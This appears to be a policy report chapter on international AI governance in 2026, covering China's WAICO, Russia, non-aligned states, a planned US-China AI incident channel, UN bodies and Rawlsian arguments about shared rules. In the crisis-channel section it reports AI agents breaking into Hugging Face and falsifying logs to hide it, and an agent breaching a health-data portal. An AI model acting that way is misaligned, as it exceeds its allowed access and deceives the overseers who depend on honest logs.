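China's main institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

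The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* contains 12 Asian and ten African states, four from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia. It includes large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the European Union or the G7. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the total was 38.

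China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November without reservations. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and would push for the organisation to begin operating. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but the Russian decree accepting it came into force on the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

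WAICO plans to work mostly on spreading AI. Xinhua reported three priorities in July: building developing countries' abilities, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governance. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that WAICO will also try to align technical standards, make different systems work together and encourage open-source software.

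Much less is public about how members will make decisions. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. Xinhua lists decision procedures among the agreement's contents but does not explain how members will vote or whether China will have special rights. The Chinese, Russian and Kazakh official summaries do not mention inspections, penalties or limits on what a member may build. According to Xinhua, joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

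WAICO also seems to leave out military AI. A Kazakh government notice on the draft agreement, carried by Mail.ru, describes the aim as common approaches to AI "exclusively for civilian purposes". With that remit, it could help a health ministry choose a model, but it could not deal with a secret project to gain a decisive advantage. Of its named members, only China has companies near the frontier, so any limits WAICO adopted on frontier AI would bind only China.

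### Rival bloc or open club

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents WAICO as an attempt to shape global governance "outside the United Nations system". This is legally correct, since WAICO rests on its own agreement, and China's government keeps the official text and receives members' ratifications. But China has presented WAICO as supporting the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

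Those who see WAICO as a rival bloc can point to what China gains from it. Schaefer calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI. This would most likely happen through standards. If members adopt technical rules that Chinese companies helped to write, Chinese products will fit those rules from the start, and changing supplier later will be expensive. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *O que é a WAICO* (2026), expects companies to face different requirements depending on which geopolitical bloc their market is closest to.

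China argues that no one else was governing AI globally. The state newspaper Economic Daily says that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries are badly under-represented. Most countries lack advanced data centres, which supports the complaint. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* reports that WAICO's agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems or values, and Xinhua reports that members can still work with anyone else.

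WAICO can be open to all and still serve China's interests, much as the World Bank has served those of the United States. Its membership rules look more open than those Amodei proposes. It would be a bloc if it required members to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology, but no such requirement has appeared. Its voting rules matter more than who can join. If Brazil and Indonesia could outvote China on a standard that Chinese companies wanted, WAICO would deserve to be treated as a shared institution. Schaefer says she will doubt that WAICO is gaining traction until a broader range of countries joins, and adds that China's earlier attempts to found bodies to govern technology have not been especially successful.

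WAICO and Pax Silica compete over who supplies AI to the world, but neither sets limits on the most dangerous systems, so their rivalry matters less for the transition than it seems. Those limits would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing. WAICO could later help spread such an agreement among countries that distrust American rules.

### Russia

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. Russia has since fallen too far behind to seek one. It is one of the few countries with its own large language models, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko says, according to Interfax. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex have built such models, but Western sanctions have cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022. Russia can still use Chinese open-weight models, which limits how far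 behind it can fall.

Moscow mainly wants to keep foreign technology under its own rules and to find customers for Russian products. Grigorenko calls for transparent rules on "extraterritorial technologies", presumably services that foreign companies run from abroad. Putin announced a commission on AI in April 2026 and put Grigorenko in charge, according to the regional site 72news. A national AI law took effect on 1 September. Russia also backed China's proposal for WAICO early, when Putin endorsed it in talks with Xi in February 2026. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman, cited by the broadcaster Vesti, described AI as a further area of cooperation with Beijing.

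Russia resists limits on military AI. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Membership of WAICO is compatible with that position if the organisation deals only with civilian AI.

Russia's main leverage is its nuclear arsenal. Its published doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical state or military sites in a way that would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. Russian officials probably had missiles, sabotage and conventional cyberattacks in mind when they wrote this, but an AI system that could disable Russian command networks or locate its submarines would threaten the same ability. Moscow would therefore have a reason to issue threats before such a system was ready, but other states might not believe them. Russian officials repeatedly made nuclear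 threats over Western arms for Ukraine, and the deliveries continued. A threat over a foreign data centre might be equally unconvincing until Russia's leaders thought they were about to lose their deterrent, and by then there would be little time to negotiate.

Russia can also harm other countries without going to war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Data centres depend on power grids and undersea cables, which are hard to protect everywhere. Russia can also obstruct monitoring, as it did in March 2024 when it used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the UN experts who tracked violations of sanctions on North Korea.

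Russia can use these tools to wreck an agreement, but not to set its terms. Washington and Beijing could cap the world's largest training runs without Russian help because Russia has so little compute. They would still need to convince Moscow that neither of them would use AI against its nuclear forces. Russia has not said in its AI documents what it would want in return for cooperating, but sanctions relief and some protection for its nuclear deterrent would be obvious requests.

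### States that decline to choose

Kazakhstan, already listed as a member of Pax Silica, signed the WAICO agreement in July. Caixin Global reports that Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and that Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Both countries want a share of the technology, and neither has a frontier lab or wants to slow one down. Kazakhstan, as a member of both groups, can seek access through either one.

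Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO agreement, which suggests that the government hopes for economic benefits. Indonesia mines more nickel than any other country, and Chinese companies own most of its nickel refineries. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 and agreed the outline of a trade deal with Washington six months later. It wants capital and training from China, and lower tariffs and investment in data centres from the United States. Microsoft promised $1.7 billion of such investment in 2024. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* said China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia by helping countries build up their AI skills.

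Brazil cares more about who writes the rules. It joined WAICO while its AI bill was still before Congress. Like the European Union's law, the bill would put heavier duties on riskier systems. In July 2025 Brazil hosted a BRICS summit whose leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. The same month Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and ordered an investigation that covered the country's treatment of American digital companies. Brazil still wants those companies to build there, and in September it offered tax breaks for data centres. China gives it another source of investment and, through WAICO, founding membership of a body that could influence standards.

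India belongs to BRICS but was not among the 37 WAICO signatories named by the end of July. It joined Pax Silica instead. Its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and it competes with China to speak for developing countries. India wants an assured supply of American chips for its own models in Indian languages. It has reason to worry about that supply, because the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip sales to India, and the Trump administration did not withdraw it until that May. India also needs rare-earth magnets from China, whose export controls made them scarce for Indian carmakers in 2025. It is unlikely to readily support limits on military AI, since it joined Russia in voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

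The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and they have gone furthest in aligning with the United States in exchange for hardware. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. The United States has since relaxed chip restrictions on the UAE after the UAE supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Saudi Arabia also buys American chips, but in 2025 its national oil company, Aramco, was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centres. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among the named signatories in July of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, though their neighbour Oman was.

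The Gulf governments want a steady flow of chips and military protection from Washington. China buys much of their oil and supplies cheap models, which gives them an alternative to mention when American terms become too strict. Their bargaining power will grow as more of the world's compute moves to their territory. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that seized a data centre would still need someone to sell it the next generation.

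## Talks and institutions that already cross the divide

Washington and Beijing are trying to set up a way to warn each other about an AI system that has gone wrong, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO provides. It would exist alongside some older military channels and new United Nations bodies. Such arrangements may only pass on information or may also set rules, but very few can check whether anyone obeys the rules.

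### What a crisis channel does

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have seen skilled intruders using American technology and hiding their activity. A crisis channel would let US officials explain what had happened before China retaliated.

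In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents before either government can call the other about one. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for calling. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls, most of them about minor events, while under Chan's the first call might come only after people had been hurt.

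Technical staff could handle most messages. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

The caller would have to disclose enough for the other side to limit the damage: which servers the agent is using, when it escaped, and whether its developer can shut it down. Those details would also help the other side's hackers. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

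The harder problem is that an attacker could call and say it was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and expects Washington to call after 90% of accidents. If Washington would tell the same story after 90% of attacks, a call wouldn't change Beijing's estimate. If the risk of exposure means Washington would call after only 30% of attacks, a call lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%. But silence then raises it to 88%, which is dangerous if the American company hasn't noticed that its agent is loose. A channel without good domestic reporting could therefore make some accidents look more like attacks.

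In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren go beyond a phone line and propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would help with false stories, because each side could learn whether the other's earlier calls had been honest.

### When calls went through and when nobody answered

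During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It used teletype instead of a telephone because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the planes were going to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking his account. If an American AI agent entered Chinese networks by accident, Beijing would find it harder to confirm that the intrusion was accidental.

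The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met regularly to review them. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The agreement did not need inspectors, because a captain could see when a Soviet destroyer cut across his bow. An agreement between states to keep their AI agents out of each other's hospitals or power grids might work similarly, provided that the victim could trace the intruder.

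China has been less willing to answer calls during a crisis. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Political disputes have also interrupted regular meetings. A 1998 US-China maritime agreement provides for talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the talks stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren use this agreement as their model because it has a narrow scope and regular meetings, but those meetings were suspended for 20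 months when relations were at their worst. If Beijing could suspend an AI channel over Taiwan in the same way, the channel would be least reliable at times when an accident could easily be mistaken for an attack.

### The road to the September summit

US-China talks on AI began at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They led to a first formal meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

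Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. An AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. The statement is a kind of rule, but neither country can check whether the other follows it.

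The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The rivalry continued, and on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

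Twelve days after that accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent says he wants the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, and suggests uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23-25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The governments would set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue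 amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what they would tell each other.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and that he expected the sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sharing test methods is compatible with that reluctance, because it would give the two governments a common way to measure danger without obliging either to hold back a model that failed the tests.

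### An unwritten rule on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quoted him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA.

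China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control", which is what he says about AI in general. Chinese officials may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but nobody can hold Beijing to it because only an American official has said so.

Even Bessent's account leaves the scope unclear. He said that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Both navies have ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which the first version would rule out and the second would allow. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how the understanding would work or how anyone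 would monitor it.

Human involvement may also mean little under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that wartime commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. An officer who approved a strike ten seconds after a computer proposed it would still satisfy Bessent's wording.

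Trump told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The statements can both be sincere, since a deal between two presidents needs no global regulator. They suggest that Washington would accept a rule agreed with Beijing more readily than one made at the UN.

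### What was working by early December

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA cited a Reuters report that the AI incident channel was not yet operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. By early December, there was no sign that the channel had opened. If an AI agent escaped now, the warning would probably depend on someone like Scott Bessent reaching someone like He Lifeng, and both men are also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

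Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries were going better, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) show.

| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Agreed in September, not yet operating in mid-November | Inform, once it opens |
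| AI dialogue | Agreed in September, with talks planned for November | Inform |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Known only from Bessent's account | Set a rule, if both sides mean the same thing |
| Maritime safety talks | Met in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November | Inform, and review rules for encounters at sea and in the air |
| Military crisis-communication group | Held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2-3 November | Inform |
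| Military crisis memorandum | Still unfinished | Could set procedures |

The Korea Times reports that the memorandum has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, so Beijing is not solely responsible for the delay. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another chance to finish it.

None of these arrangements lets either country inspect the other's AI projects. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. His view is a fair assessment of 2026, though few people in 2025 would have predicted an incident channel.

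### Three nuclear powers in one room

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin for 90 minutes, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes the four points of their joint declaration. They promised to promote UN reform and to increase supplies of refined petroleum products. They told the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. They also affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

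The declaration does not mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb noted when it printed the full text. It sets no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The leaders made no promise not to use AI against one another's nuclear forces, although the meeting was an obvious occasion for one.

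Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev repeated it in 1985, two years before their countries agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. The five oldest nuclear powers adopted it in January 2022, in a statement TASS published. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. In the 2022 statement, the five countries also said that their missiles were not aimed at one another, and each committed to strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised or accidental launch. Neither pledge appears in the Shenzhen declaration, so the three leaders promised less on nuclear weapons in 2026 than their governments had in 2022.

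They met nine months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026) reports that the treaty expired in February 2026 after Trump did not respond to Moscow's offer of a one-year extension.

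Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. Beijing has refused because its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). China would have much the same reason to resist a freeze on compute.

New START's decline is a bad sign for AI limits, since warheads are easier to define and count than AI systems. But when Russia suspended the treaty, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Moscow gives up little by sending these notices, and they protect it from the United States misreading a launch. An AI incident channel would have the same advantages.

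### The United Nations

Most countries were not at Shenzhen, and China's official position is that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this position when a reporter asked whether talks between China and the US would be enough. He said China would continue both those talks and its work through the UN.

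The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. The Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI.

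TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI* explains that the panel is partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. At their first meeting in March, Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, told them that they served in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. This protects them from pressure but gives them no right to demand anything, so if OpenAI or DeepSeek declines to show the panel an unreleased model, it has to work from public information. The panel also reports once a year, and a frontier model can be out of date in less than a year.

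Agreed facts could still matter. Governments misjudge their strategic situation partly because they disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and an assessment signed by both Chinese and American scientists would be harder for either government to dismiss as the other's propaganda. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has produced shared assessments of this kind on global warming, but its findings were not binding, and emissions continued to rise for decades.

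On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked for more. He called on states to develop, within the next year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The elements he described were more modest: common terminology, comparable safety assessments, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries that want to test AI themselves (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Most of these would improve information, but only the oversight could check anyone. He did not say who would carry it out or what powers they would have.

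By the end of the summit, the request had softened. The call from Bridgetown asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. A framework without those two countries could improve safety almost everywhere except where superintelligence is most likely to appear.

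### Scientists and former officials

Researchers have had an easier time than diplomats because they can explore ideas without committing a government to them. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held talks on AI and security with American experts since 2019. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* reports that participants in the latest round worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks and compared what each side means by "loss of control". They also played through scenarios involving non-state attackers and AI systems that behave inconsistently, and discussed how to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons.

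The work on vocabulary is useful because an incident channel would need an agreed definition of losing control of a system, and Chinese officials use "control" in several senses. If the experts have already settled on a definition, officials can use it.

Unofficial groups have also tried to work out where official talks should start. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find common ground, and sets aside subjects that are too sensitive. Tsinghua CISS recommends beginning with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither government wants terrorists to have such tools, and the two can cooperate against this threat without either giving up a lead over the other.

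Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes postponing red lines and limits on releasing models until smaller steps have restored some trust, and handling export controls separately. The 2024 Geneva meeting supports separating export controls, since they dominated the conversation there. But China may not agree to this, because access to chips is what it most wants from Washington and safety cooperation is one of the few things it can offer in return.

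Seven years of unofficial talks have produced shared terms and scenarios, but it is difficult to say how much they have influenced what governments have officially done. The participants, who include former officials and government advisers, can pass ideas to governments but have no authority over laboratories in either country. During the Cold War, Western and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 and helped prepare for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Governments could sign that treaty because they already had instruments that detected most of the tests it banned.

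## Which rules states with different values could share

The partial test ban did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to change its political system, which made it easier for both to sign. Some possible AI rules would not require this either, but others, such as a ban on using AI to watch whole populations, would change how some signatories govern their own people.

### Facts, interests and values

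The American and Chinese governments both say that people should keep control of AI, but they could still disagree about any rule meant to ensure it. They may disagree about the facts, such as how likely an AI system is to escape. Their interests may conflict, because a limit on training holds back the country in the lead more than the one behind it. They may also have different values, since American officials think the people in control should answer to voters, and Chinese officials think they should answer to the Communist Party.

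Evidence can narrow a disagreement about facts. If one government puts the risk of losing control of AI at 5% and another puts it at 40%, joint tests could bring their estimates closer, if both trust the tests. When states' interests conflict, they need a bargain in which the side that gives up more gets something in return, such as chips. Neither evidence nor bargaining works for a difference in values. No experiment can show whether officials should be able to read citizens' messages, and a government that thinks its survival depends on reading them will not give up that power for chips. States can instead look for a rule that each supports for its own reasons, or leave the subject out of the agreement.

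Discussing facts does little to resolve a conflict of interests. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans raised facts about runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation was mainly concerned with access to chips.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also think today's moral agreement is shallower than it looks. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once technology has made both plentiful, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their aims will diverge.

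Superintelligence could bring disagreements over values sooner. States that agree today on preventing pandemics might disagree about whether AI systems can have rights, whether people may merge with machines, or whether a religious community may keep AI out of its schools.

### Rawls's terms for societies that are not liberal

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that liberal democracies should accept some non-liberal societies as equals. He calls these societies "decent". A decent society does not attack others, protects basic human rights, and consults all its main groups before making decisions. Its officials must also sincerely believe that the law serves everyone's good.

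Rawls's short list of human rights includes life and subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labour, personal property, equal treatment of similar cases, and enough liberty of conscience to allow freedom of religion. It does not include an equal vote, and Rawls allows a decent society to reserve some offices for members of one faith. He thinks liberal states should not press such a society to change, because contempt causes resentment and a society that others respect is more likely to reform itself.

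To find fair terms, Rawls imagines representatives of liberal and decent societies choosing rules without knowing how large or powerful their own society is. None of them would let the winner of a race to superintelligence dominate the rest, because each might turn out to represent a society that lost.

A state might ban opposition parties and censor the press, yet have leaders who fear losing control of AI. How Rawls would treat it depends on how it treats its own people. If it protects basic rights and consults its people, it is "decent" and helps to choose the rules. If it protects those rights but gives people no real say in politics, it is a "benevolent absolutism", which may defend itself but has no part in choosing the rules. If it persecutes a minority, it is an "outlaw state", even if it threatens nobody abroad. Other states may condemn it, deny it economic help and, in grave cases,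 intervene by force.

The Japan Times' *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020) used these categories in a debate about China. In 2022 the UN's human rights office found that China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. If China did commit such crimes, it is an outlaw state by Rawls's standard. Russia became one by invading Ukraine, if not before. Democracies can be outlaw states too, since Rawls applies the term to any society that fights for wealth or power.

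As *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out, Rawls gives outlaw states, benevolent absolutisms and very poor societies no equal say in choosing the terms. For AI, this could exclude the government that controls the second-largest group of data centres. Rawls does not forbid deals with such a government. He leaves the handling of outlaw states largely to political judgement, so a democracy could sign an AI treaty with one, much as the United States signed missile treaties with the Soviet Union. But his theory gives little guidance on what to agree with the governments it excludes.

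### A shared principle or a truce

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes two ways in which people with opposing beliefs can support the same rules. One is a modus vivendi, or working truce, such as a treaty between two rival states that each keeps only while it would gain nothing by breaking it. The other is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the rules as morally right, though for different reasons. One person may support religious freedom because of her faith, and another because he values individual liberty.

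Rawls distinguishes a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus by asking whether each side would still support the rules if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both thought rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion, so each tolerated the other only while it was too weak to impose its own faith.

The same test applies to AI rules. Suppose the censoring state takes the lead in AI. It would still have reason to support a ban on systems that nobody can control, because it fears such systems more than it fears its rivals. It would have much less reason to keep a promise not to use AI to find its rivals' submarines. The ban would survive a shift in power, although Rawls would not count support based on self-interest as a true overlapping consensus. But that support depends on the state believing that the systems cannot be controlled,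 and it might quickly abandon the ban if its engineers said they had solved the control problem.

A truce can also become an agreement that states accept as right. Rawls thinks this happens gradually, as states see each other keeping the rules and come to trust one another. He compares it to the acceptance of religious toleration, which was reluctant at first and took generations in Europe. The transition to superintelligence, however, may take only a few years.

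The British philosopher John Gray is more willing to accept a truce. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that people can live well in many incompatible ways, some of which cannot be ranked against each other. A soldier and a monk, for example, each have virtues that the other's life leaves little room for. Gray therefore thinks people with different ways of life need common institutions to live in peace, but not common values. He was writing mainly about groups within a society, though the magazine Noema has related his ideas to the clash between the liberal order and states such as China and Russia.

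Gray would ask less of the censoring state than Rawls does. It could join an AI agreement without becoming liberal, or even "decent" in Rawls's sense, as long as it accepted the common institution. But Gray does not guarantee that every government could join, because he believes in universal evils and calls some regimes "thoroughly illegitimate".

He also explains why a shared principle may do little to settle a dispute. Communities in Israel and Northern Ireland can appeal to the same idea of justice and reach opposite conclusions, because their interests and their versions of history differ. States could likewise disagree about what "fair access to AI" requires. China might take it to mean an end to chip controls, while the United States might take it to mean access for countries that pose no military threat.

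Critics doubt that Gray's truce is as neutral as it sounds. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that a warrior nation might prefer fighting to coexistence, and that even peaceful groups disagree about what coexistence means, since one group regards as interference what another regards as normal conduct. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argues that under modern conditions any half-decent truce will look more liberal than Gray supposes. An AI agreement partly supports Mehta's argument. Inspectors would need honest records, and engineers who reported accidents would need protection from prison, so even a state that rejects free speech would have to allow some of it in its laboratories.

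### Five rules

The table applies these ideas to the question of whether liberal and authoritarian governments could accept each of five possible rules without changing their political systems.

| Rule | Main source of disagreement | Compatible with both systems? |
|---|---|---|
| No uncontrolled self-improvement | Facts about the danger, and the leader's interest in speed | Yes |
| No AI launch of nuclear weapons | Facts about what counts as a human decision | Yes |
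| Notice of serious AI incidents | Interest in secrecy | Yes, if the notices stay narrow |
| Limits on AI-enabled repression | Values | Not at home, but perhaps abroad |
| Rules for what AIs may say | Values | Only for a few shared dangers |

Leading developers already use AI to help build AI, so a total ban on the practice would come too late. A shared rule could instead require human approval at certain points, such as before a system trains its successor or changes its own goals. Neither democracies nor one-party states depend on letting AI improve itself unsupervised, and a ruling party that insists on controlling everything has a particular reason to fear an AI it can't control.

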